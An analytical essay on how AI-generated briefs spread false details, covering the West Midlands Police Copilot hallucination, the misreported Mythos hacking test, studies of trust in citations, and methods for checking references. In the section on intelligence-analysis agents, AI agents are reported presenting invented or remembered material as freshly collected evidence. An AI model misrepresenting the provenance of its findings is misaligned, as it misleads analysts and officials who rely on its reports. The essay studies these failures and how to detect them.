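Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. If each reader has a 2% chance of spotting a false claim, the chance that at least one of them does is 98% with 200 readers (1 − 0.98^200) and 18% with ten. Readers differ in expertise, though, and one specialist with a security clearance may be as likely to spot the error as hundreds of casual readers combined.

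Those specialists may also have better evidence than outsiders. The NSA has a key role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing new models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), so defence analysts may be able to check some claims about hacking ability against the government's own tests. Outsiders have fewer test results to consult because in June 2026 the administration told the Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, to stop publishing its reports, according to The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*.

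### An invented football match

On 6 November 2025 the English club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without Maccabi's fans. The city's Safety Advisory Group had decided to bar them, mainly because of what West Midlands Police told it. In a written report to the group, the police said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

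The evidence that AI was involved is an officer's admission to the police inspectorate that the match was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief inspector, Cooke (2026), recounts the admission in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*.

Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, had given Parliament a different explanation. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" for the error. He said it was one element in a document of eight or nine pages and that the force stood by the "key tenets", according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. On 6 January he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot.

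The dates rule out the invented match as the cause of the fans' ban. The sequence of events below combines Cooke's letter with the findings in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

| October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | Police brief the group orally, without major errors |
| 8 | Police recommend that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9 | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale |
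| 10 | Police reply with a letter containing false claims, some of the information coming from an AI search |
| 16 | Police brief the group again, without repeating those claims, and the group bars the fans |
| 24 | The group reconsiders, using a written report that includes the invented match |

The AI search behind the 10 October letter matters more than the match. Police had at first planned for Maccabi's fans to attend. The "tipping point" was their assessment of disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam began with a Copilot query. AI output about the disorder had therefore reached the group's chair six days before the ban.

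Some of the claims were badly wrong, though the published findings don't separate Copilot's errors from the officers' own. Police wrote in the later report that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a number Guildford described as a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris.

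The findings don't establish that the group would have decided differently without the AI output, though it may have made the ban more likely, or harder to reverse on 24 October. Cooke notes that the false claims would have been in the commanders' minds on 16 October, even though nobody repeated them at the meeting. But the police were already leaning towards a ban before they sent the letter, and they had real intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". It isn't clear when the Copilot query took place. Cooke's preliminary diagnosis was confirmation bias, and the AI material fits that well because it gave officers more support for a conclusion they were already inclined to reach.

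The force had a system for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the written report never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The Home Affairs Committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told Guildford about it. It also criticised the advisory group for not challenging what the police told it, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

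Much of the outside scrutiny depended on someone leaking the report, which contained sensitive intelligence, to the media. The Sunday Times then asked the Dutch police about details in it, some of which they did not recognise. By mid-January the home secretary had declared no confidence in Guildford, partly because of the denial that AI had played a role, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026).

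### Agents that remember their evidence

The police used a chatbot as a search engine, but some analysts want AI to take over more of the reasoning. This includes structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for reducing bias, such as listing rival explanations and testing each against the evidence. These techniques normally require a group of trained people and a lot of time. In June 2026, *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Dimyanoglu, 2026) described building a team of AI agents to do this kind of work on security threats. Dimyanoglu's answer to the title's question was "Apparently Not." The agents presented material they had invented or remembered as evidence they had collected.

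Material the agent remembers from training is the harder of the two to deal with, because much of it is true. An agent asked who attacked a power company might recall that a certain group favours a certain piece of software, but the group may have abandoned that software since the model's training data was collected. If the agent lists this as a finding from today's search, an analyst will treat an old association as fresh evidence. To catch the error, the analyst has to ask which document the agent retrieved and when, because checking whether the statement was ever true won't expose it.

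Using several agents may not help much. People work in groups in large part because members bring different knowledge. If the agents all run on the same model, they have the same learned knowledge, so their agreement should count for little more than one agent's answer, as with the five copied reports on Quillon-3's design.

This was one person's weekend project, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. It also doesn't support a general conclusion about AI in intelligence analysis, because a different model, or software that rejects any evidence not backed by a retrieved document, might do much better.

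### How Mythos "broke into" classified systems

A claim about a frontier model's abilities can also be wrong when no AI wrote it. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command and had said it in private. The witnesses listed on the Senate Banking Committee's page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), came from an industry association and three research institutes, so none of them could speak for the NSA.

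Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models. Virtual Uncle's blog post *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* gives a longer version of the remark, including the words "thank God it was Anthropic". The Economist then accurately quoted the line about classified systems in an article about US restrictions on Anthropic's models, but did not mention that it referred to a test. The item drew little attention at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*.

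About a week later it spread widely, and people changed different parts of it:

- Social media users turned a senator's account of a private conversation into "NSA confirms".
- Mishra (2026), in *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, kept "almost all" in the text but wrote "all" in the headline.
- Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* moved the remark to a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would have made it sound better informed.
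- it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* gave the date of the hearing as the date of the test, and described the test as a key trigger for the export controls that followed a day later.

The last of these changes introduced a causal claim based only on a coincidence of dates. Senator Warner's office (2026) has since said that the concern behind the controls was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards).

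On 21 June Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, posted a clarification, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Joshi thought the remark should not be read literally, since the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". "It was a mistake not to have added caveats," Joshi wrote, as quoted in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. An editor at NewsGuard, which rates media credibility, told Straight Arrow that such corrections often don't reach the people who believed the original claim.

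In a joint test by Anthropic and the intelligence agencies, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, according to an unnamed US official quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems*. The official said this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in the same time. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), adds that nobody can exploit anything on a classified network without first getting onto it.

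The official's account doesn't show that Mythos failed to break in, either. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and the public still doesn't know which systems were involved or how far the model got. A careful brief would report Warner's statement as second-hand, add the official's narrower version, and leave the rest open.

Even the debunking went beyond the evidence. According to Virtual Uncle, the credible reading is that the NSA used replicas of its networks, but Straight Arrow describes a test on the classified networks themselves. The blogger's post was written to correct a misquotation, but it also seems to misattribute a comparison between AI and encryption to Warner. The comparison closely follows a passage in The Economist's own voice.

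No evidence links any of these changes to AI. Unlike the claim about the West Ham match, this one was based on a real test, so a reporter could find an official who knew about it. When a match is invented, there is nobody to ask, but anyone with a list of past fixtures can quickly refute it.

### Would classified review catch the error?

George argues that governments should treat fabricated research as a national security problem. A false reference or a confident but wrong summary could distort a threat assessment, and officials might act on it before anyone noticed the error. George compares this with a US court order that relied on nonexistent cases. An appeals court vacated that order, but no similar process could reverse a commander's action based on a false assessment. The danger is greatest on obscure technical subjects, where models fabricate more and fewer people can check. George's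 most serious example is nuclear arms control, where inspection regimes exist to give each side confidence in the evidence. George concedes that no public case shows AI-generated citations undermining a nuclear assessment.

George's three main examples are ENISA's threat reports, South Africa's draft policy and the US report on children's health. All three were public documents, and none was an intelligence assessment. They show that government offices can release documents with false references, which is a reason to worry about less visible offices, but they can't show whether the same would happen with a classified assessment. George also cites an experiment in which five language models tended to escalate simulated crises. That finding is relevant to whether to take a model's advice in a crisis, which is a separate issue from fabricated evidence.

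Intelligence agencies can reasonably reply that their analysts work under sourcing standards that most consultancies and ministries lack, and that colleagues argue over an assessment before it goes out. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, cites a 2024 study that describes intelligence work as a social process of sharing information, considering other views and coordinating judgements. An analyst who cites a nonexistent source has a good chance of finding out when a sceptical colleague asks them to defend it. Whether the standards are clear enough for AI-assisted work is disputed, and *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) called for an update to make clear who owns the analysis.

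Review failed before AI was involved, when a formal estimate that passed through several US agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* partly blames the question, which was what evidence there was that Iraq had such weapons. Asking how confident the analysts were might have produced a more nuanced answer. GPTZero suspects that a similarly loaded request led to KPMG's case studies. Reviewers who check each source in turn may miss an error in the question. The agencies have since reformed their methods, so the Iraq failure is a poor guide to how often review fails now.

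The West Midlands case supports both sides. The force's intelligence unit might well have caught the invented match if it had reviewed the report. But an officer under pressure to justify a decision bypassed the unit and used an unauthorised tool. Someone in a defence ministry could take a similar shortcut.

George cites no test of how often classified review catches false references, and the lack of public failures is weak evidence that review works. If ten false claims had passed review, and each had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 60% chance that none had become public (0.95^10). A direct test would be to plant false references in draft assessments and count how many the reviewers find.

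## Why readers accept these analyses and whether decisions change

An aide who has an hour to read a brief and check its 60 references has less than a minute for each reference. The aide therefore has to rely on signs of careful work, such as fluent prose, a long reference list, technical detail and a respected institution's name.

*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility". Such cues were never proof, but they were useful because they took effort to produce. Suppose 50% of careful briefs and 10% of careless ones had long reference lists. A reader who started out thinking a brief had a 50% chance of being careful could raise that to 83% on seeing a long list. If chatbots let careless authors add long lists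 as often as careful ones do, the chance stays at 50%.

AI also makes the other cues easy to produce. A model's prose is just as smooth when its facts are wrong, and it can generate "900 billion parameters" as easily as "very large". A model can't give a brief a consultancy's reputation, but a consultant can publish a chatbot's draft under the firm's logo, and readers will assume that the firm's experts stand behind it.

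Complex language can lose its value as a cue to the quality of a scientific manuscript. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that more complex language tended to go with better peer-review results in papers written without AI, but with worse results in AI-assisted papers.

It is less certain that fluency itself makes AI errors believable. *New sources of inaccuracy* calls this idea speculative and says it needs testing. The evidence on length is better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that included "I am not sure" made people less confident, so readers do respond to caveats that remain after summarizing.

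### Do citations make people trust an answer?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links from a Google search for the answer, while others got random links from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

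Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, they found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or only about 0.13. A gain that small could easily be due to chance, especially as the analysis treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people.

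*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions about public affairs, with or without references. Invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. The results may differ from Ding and colleagues' because a random link can look wrong at a glance, whereas an invented one can look fine until someone opens it. The fabricated article in the Quillon-3 brief would also look fine, since its title matches the subject. However, the effect on trust was significant for only three of the nine questions, one of which was about jobs replaced by AI.

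Experts may be harder to fool. In *Search Arena* (2025), users who compared two answers from AI search tools favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, found that researchers clearly preferred citations that supported the text and were less drawn to long lists of citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges preferred fewer, more varied citations and marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch in the answer itself, but to spot a misattributed claim they have to check the source.

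### How often people open the sources

People rarely open the sources cited in AI summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without a summary. The study was observational, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

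Readers rarely checked sources even before chatbots. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020) found that only about one in 300 page views led to a click on a reference. Many of those readers had little reason to check, since a wrong answer would have had no consequences for them.

Some people don't check references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked references most often with ChatGPT, but only about 12% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people hovered over a citation, which showed its web address, in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Those who found a random link this way didn't trust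 later answers any less.

Readers who never check an analysis could still learn which tools to trust if they found out about mistakes afterwards. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on science, logic and probability. Participants answered, discussed some of the questions with an AI adviser, and could then change their answers. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

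An official who reads about a frontier model's design usually gets no feedback, like the people without feedback described above. If the developer never publishes the parameter count, the official won't be corrected when the tool gets it wrong, and won't learn how often the tool is wrong about such things even after years of using it.

### More facts and more errors

Technical detail can persuade people even as accuracy falls. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with AI models instructed to change their minds using one of several strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3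 points more persuasion.

The instruction to use facts also made the models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven claims, were inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about one claim, were inaccurate.

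The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model soon runs out of facts it can state accurately. Training models to persuade doesn't always reduce their accuracy. Training them to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

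A written brief would probably have less effect than these conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. And most people who request a brief want information, not persuasion. The results are more relevant to reports that a company publishes to win clients, because the people writing those reports have a reason to ask for as many supporting examples as possible.

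### Do officials behave differently?

Education gives officials some protection. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust less among graduates and people who had worked in technology. But those groups already trusted AI answers more than other people did, so they weren't necessarily more sceptical overall. Cruz argues in *Unreliable yet influential?* that politicians can be expected to be more aware than ordinary citizens of interest groups' intentions. That may help them discount a lobbyist's brief, but not notice an invented footnote in one from a trusted institution.

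In 2020, researchers sent US state legislators letters written by students and by GPT-3, an early language model. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, response rates differed by only 2%. Legislators have reason to answer constituents regardless of how well they write, so a reply doesn't show that a legislator believed the letter.

In another experiment, conducted in late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 state legislators about AI policy (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some received a story, such as one about a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition, some received expert information, and others received only basic details about the sender. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the basic email, and expert information raised it by about as much. Engagement meant clicking a link or signing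 up for a webinar, so the experiment shows what gets legislators' attention but not whether it changes their minds.

*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) provides the best evidence on decisions. A staff member of a state legislature's Veterans Caucus briefed legislators individually on randomly selected bills. Briefings raised the number of legislators who cosponsored a bill by 60%. When the staff member pointed out a drafting flaw in one bill, the legislators who heard this were less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it.

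Briefings can change what legislators do, and the effect may spread beyond the people who receive them. The dissertation *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) found that cues from colleagues determined far more of legislators' positions than earlier studies had suggested. But a caucus's own staff gave the technical briefings in that study in person, on a narrow set of bills. An unsolicited PDF about a frontier model might have much less influence.

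### False details, false beliefs and changed decisions

A bad analysis can distort policy at three levels:

- A false detail is an error in what a reader is told, such as the 900 billion parameters in the Quillon-3 brief.
- A false belief about capability is a reader's mistaken view of what a model can or can't do.
- A changed decision is one that an official would have made differently with accurate information.

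False details are well documented in articles about Mythos and in official reports on other AI subjects. The evidence that readers form false beliefs is mostly indirect. Experiments show that people trust answers with invalid references and follow advisers that are always wrong, but the participants were mostly members of the public or students. No study appears to compare what officials believe about a frontier model before and after they read an AI-generated analysis of it.

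There is no documented case in which an AI-generated analysis of a frontier model changed a government decision. The closest case, the ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans, is on another subject. There, AI output reached the decision-makers but may have made no difference. The lack of cases is partly due to a lack of research. Tran and colleagues point out that regulators' demand for evidence, as well as its supply, needs further study.

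A false belief changes a decision only if it makes a different option look best. Suppose the defence staff can replace its old computers for £2 million, which would prevent a break-in that would cost £20 million. Replacement is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 10%, and the true chance is 15%. A brief reporting that Quillon-3 failed all its hacking tests might lower the commander's estimate to 5%, so the commander postpones the work and accepts an expected loss of £3 million to save £2 million. A brief that exaggerates the model's ability might raise the estimate to 40%. That estimate is also wrong, but the commander replaces the computers, as they would have with accurate information.

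If the true chance were 5%, the exaggerated brief would be the harmful one, because it would lead the commander to spend £2 million to avoid an expected loss of £1 million.

Officials who underrate a model may let a developer release it without testing, or leave hospitals and power companies unprepared for attacks. Officials who overrate it may restrict a useful product or buy it for work it can't do. If they overrate a rival country's model, they may relax safety rules at home to catch up. Officials who have heard many false alarms may also ignore an accurate warning and underrate a later model.

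### The case for worrying less

A sceptic can point out that governments have always worked with unreliable documents. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations (claims credited to a source) in medical writing. It found that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and the error rate did not improve over that time. An earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%, but the later method gives 17.0% for the same studies, so the lower figure doesn't mean that authors became more careful.

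Legislators also overlooked errors before AI. Zelizer recounts that in 1971 a member of the Texas House of Representatives wrote a prank resolution praising Albert DeSalvo, known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control", and the House passed it unanimously.

The sceptic can add that false references often don't affect the findings. ENISA, for example, corrected its links and said its content was still valid. An office with no specialist staff may also have to choose between an imperfect AI-generated brief and no brief at all. Schiff and Schiff found that legislatures with more resources engaged much more with the emails in their study, although those with less access to information arguably need it most.

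Human authors also make citation errors, so not every wrong citation in an AI-generated analysis is a new problem, but that doesn't show that these analyses are as reliable as human ones. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, even Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the leading developers' models, cited pages that didn't support the facts 23% of the time. The rate for human authors in the medical studies was 16.9%, but the comparison is rough because the AI judge was strict and the medical studies mostly examined published research articles. A fair test would compare briefs that people and AI tools wrote on the same subject to the same deadline. Even if the error rate is the same, an office that uses AI to produce three times as many briefs will expose its readers to three times as many errors.

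When authors say their conclusions stand, it matters what those conclusions rested on. ENISA's main statistics rested on its own data, but in other cases a conclusion that survives the removal of its evidence may never have depended on it. If so, the authors had already made up their minds and added references afterwards, which made the conclusion seem better supported than it was. West Midlands Police could stand by its case without the invented match partly because officers were already leaning towards a ban. Even when authors didn't rely on a false claim, their readers may have.

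The argument about poorly resourced offices is the hardest to dismiss. *Learning from AVA* (2026) studies AVA, an AI tool that answers questions using World Bank reports. People who used it for policy work said it made dense statistics easier to read and evidence easier to verify. These opinions don't show that the resulting policies were better. Participants also valued the tool's recommendations partly because they came in compact, citable formats, which are among the cues of credibility that AI has made easy to produce. Those cues are more trustworthy in AVA's case because it draws on a curated collection.

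Most officials don't use a tool like that. According to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate in the public sector, and workers have largely adopted them on their own initiative. The survey also raises the possibility that rising expectations are absorbing the productivity gains. If so, officials can't spend the time they save on checking. An AI-generated brief can still be better than nothing, as long as its errors don't concern the facts the decision depends on.

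### A trial with sound and unsound briefs

A randomised trial could measure whether a bad brief changes decisions. Researchers would recruit officials and legislative staff and give each of them one of three briefs. All three would describe the same imaginary model, such as Quillon-3, to avoid spreading false claims about a real one, and the researchers could write a system card for participants to consult. One brief would correctly report that the model passed two of nine hacking tests, another would say it passed none, and the third would say it passed all nine. The briefs would otherwise match in style, length and number of references.

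Before and after reading, participants would estimate the chance that the model could break into an old computer system. They would then decide whether to replace the computers or postpone the work. The researchers would use the estimates to detect false beliefs and the choices to detect changed decisions. They would also record which sources each person opened, and explain the deception at the end.

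Such a trial would be feasible but would need hundreds of participants. If 30% of people given the sound brief postponed the work, compared with 45% of those told that the model had failed every test, the researchers would need about 160 people per group, or 480 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 350 per group.

This design would measure the effect of errors, but not whether AI helps or harms overall. For that, the researchers would need to add briefs that human analysts and AI tools each wrote from the same sources in the same amount of time, with any errors left uncorrected.

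A field trial could use real work, as Zelizer did. An office that relies on AI-generated briefs could randomly choose half of them for a full source check before anyone reads them, then compare the decisions that follow from the checked and unchecked briefs. The researchers would not have to plant false claims. But if they later found a serious error in an unchecked brief, they would have to tell its readers immediately, even though the correction could hide the effect they were trying to measure.

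## Checking that references exist

A full source check starts by confirming that each cited work exists. This step is mostly clerical, and software can do much of it, but the software also wrongly flags many real works, so a person has to judge the results.

### The procedure

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a method in enough detail for someone else to copy it. İlter applied it to 9,281 references from 50 survey papers on language models. With authors and year added to the comparison of titles, it runs like this:

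1. Extract every reference and split it into title, authors, year, publication and identifier. The usual identifier is a DOI, a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article.
2. Resolve the identifier by looking it up in the DOI registry, or on arXiv for a preprint, to see which work it belongs to.
3. Compare the title, authors and year on record with those printed. İlter's software scores the similarity of two titles letter by letter and accepts 85% or more.
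4. If the reference has no identifier, or the identifier doesn't confirm it, search for the title in several large databases, such as Crossref and OpenAlex.
5. Ask a person to judge whatever remains.

"Not found" should mean that every search finished and returned nothing similar. If a database was down, the right entry is "not checked", because a search that didn't finish is no evidence against a reference.

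Extraction errors ruined İlter's first audit. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in the same 50 papers did not lead to a source. The software had read them from PDFs, where the space after a DOI often disappears, so it looked up DOIs with the next word attached. It also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files. The corrected version, from November, found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations the first version had flagged.

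İlter made the final judgements with an AI assistant's help, and no one else repeated them. But even if the four unresolved cases were all false, the rate would be only 0.19%. Governments and consultancies usually publish their reports as PDFs, so anyone checking them should check a sample of the flags by hand before quoting an error rate.

### Why a working link proves little

In the reviews that GPT-4o wrote for Linardon and colleagues, 33 of the fabricated references came with a DOI. Twelve of the DOIs did not work. The other 21 opened real articles on unrelated subjects, so a reader who checked only that each link opened would have accepted almost two-thirds of these references.

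*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a checker that only looked up whether a reference's DOI was registered. On a benchmark of real and false references, the checker caught 22% of the false ones. Many references have no DOI, including more than half of the real ones in the benchmark.

A wrong identifier doesn't prove fabrication either. İlter found 30 real works printed with an identifier that belonged to something else. Conversely, two of the 13 references that İlter counted as fabricated each carried the correct arXiv number of the paper it distorted. One gave the number of the well-known paper Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title, which makes it a corrupted citation under the definitions used here. The link would have opened the right paper, and only comparing the authors and title would have exposed the error.

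### What is left for a person

Bienz and colleagues report that their software usually leaves 5 to 10 references per paper to check by hand, out of bibliographies of 30 to more than 100. The software uses no AI and accepts only exact matches.

For the remaining references, Linardon and colleagues searched several databases by author and by title. If they found nothing, they checked the journal volume and issue that should have contained the article. This last step is the most decisive, just as the journal editors' replies were in the case of South Africa's draft policy. If a different article is on the cited pages, the reference is wrong at least about where the work appeared.

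The checker also needs a rule for references that only partly match a real work. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) treats a reference as false if its reviewers could find no corresponding work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, did not match. A reference that gets one detail of a real paper wrong therefore passes.

Of the 326 references that İlter reviewed after the automatic searches, only 13 were fabricated. The searches had marked eight of those as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. A reviewer who looked only at references marked "not found" or "wrong identifier" would have missed those eight.

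### How current tools do it

In October, Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, adapted the procedure for examiners who mark computing dissertations. Their version needs only an ordinary chatbot. The examiner first asks the chatbot whether it can find each referenced publication, and requests a link. In a second prompt, the examiner asks it to compare each field of the references it found with the record. Finally, the examiner checks whether the cited passages support the text for a sample of references, favouring those behind the dissertation's central claims.

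Ali and Elawady tested the first two stages on 100 citations, including ten invented references and ten corrupted ones that they had planted. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten invented references. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine and missed one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. The chatbots were less reliable on corrupted references, and Ali and Elawady don't report how many real references were wrongly flagged. The sample of invented references is also small, so a checker that catches only 80% of them would still catch all ten about one time in nine.

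Naser checked a sample of the database scores described earlier against the web. All 75 confirmed matches were real, but so were 8 of the 75 references marked as hallucinated.

Naser also trained a classifier that uses 27 features of the reference itself, such as the number of authors, and requires no database. Another feature is whether "et al." appears, which it did in 22% of the real references and 5% of the false ones. The classifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for labeling every reference "real". It was less accurate on references from models that were not in its training data. It is therefore useful for deciding which references to look up first, but not for rejecting any without looking them up.

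In *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, Shmatko and Esau describe the commercial tool used in several of the investigations in earlier sections. The tool first sets aside references that nobody could check online, such as private letters. For the rest, it searches GPTZero's own database, outside bibliographic databases and the open web, then compares six fields of each reference with the closest sources it finds. It uses fixed rules to reach a verdict from this comparison, giving most weight to the title and authors.

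A reference is marked "fake" if its title or authors don't match, so this category includes real papers cited with the wrong authors. A citation that is only a web address also counts as fake if the link is dead. A report with many old web links could therefore look much worse than it is.

### How often the tools are wrong

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. They work at GESIS, a German social science institute, and did not help make the tools. The table compares their results with those of Kim and colleagues and with the figures developers published for their own methods.

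| Tool or method | Measured by | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 | Ali and Elawady (own method) | 10 of 10 invented | Not reported |
| Staged prompts, Gemini Flash 3.5 | Ali and Elawady (own method) | 9 of 10 invented | Not reported |
| GPTZero | Shmatko and Esau (own product) | 49 of 52 | 2 of 419 |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 32 of 33 | 36 of 71 |
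| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 31 of 33 | 34 of 71 |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 29 of 33 | 28 of 71 |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 24 of 33 | 53 of 71 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 18 of 33 | 20 of 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% |

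The table can't be used to rank the tools because their test sets differ too much. GPTZero took its 419 real references from peer-reviewed papers, which databases cover well. Badalova and Mayr used only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problem references, and they counted faults such as a wrong DOI as problems. An office should hesitate to expect GPTZero's 0.5% false-alarm rate on government reports until someone outside the company has measured the rate on such reports.

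Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references, but also led it to flag more real ones. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, although every database lacks many real papers. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all of them, or if its details conflict with the record. Their own tool, which passes only unresolved cases to a model with search, caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. But they developed it alongside the benchmark, so they treat these results as an upper bound on its performance.

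A model that checks references from memory makes more mistakes on recent papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. The two newest Anthropic models in the test showed almost no increase in errors on recent papers, but an office using an older model could reject much of the genuine literature on current frontier models.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a report has 492 footnotes, 26 of them false, as in the ENISA case, and a checker flags 95% of the false footnotes and 5% of the true ones. (The checker's rates are illustrative and don't describe any particular tool.) It will flag about 25 false footnotes (0.95 × 26 = 24.7) and about 23 of the 466 true ones (0.05 × 466 = 23.3), so about half of the 48 flags will be false alarms.

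In general, if *p* is the share of references that are false, *d* the share of false ones that the checker catches, and *f* the share of true ones that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The rarer false references are, the less likely a flag is to be correct. At the 0.14% rate that İlter found, fewer than one in 35 of the same checker's flags would be correct.

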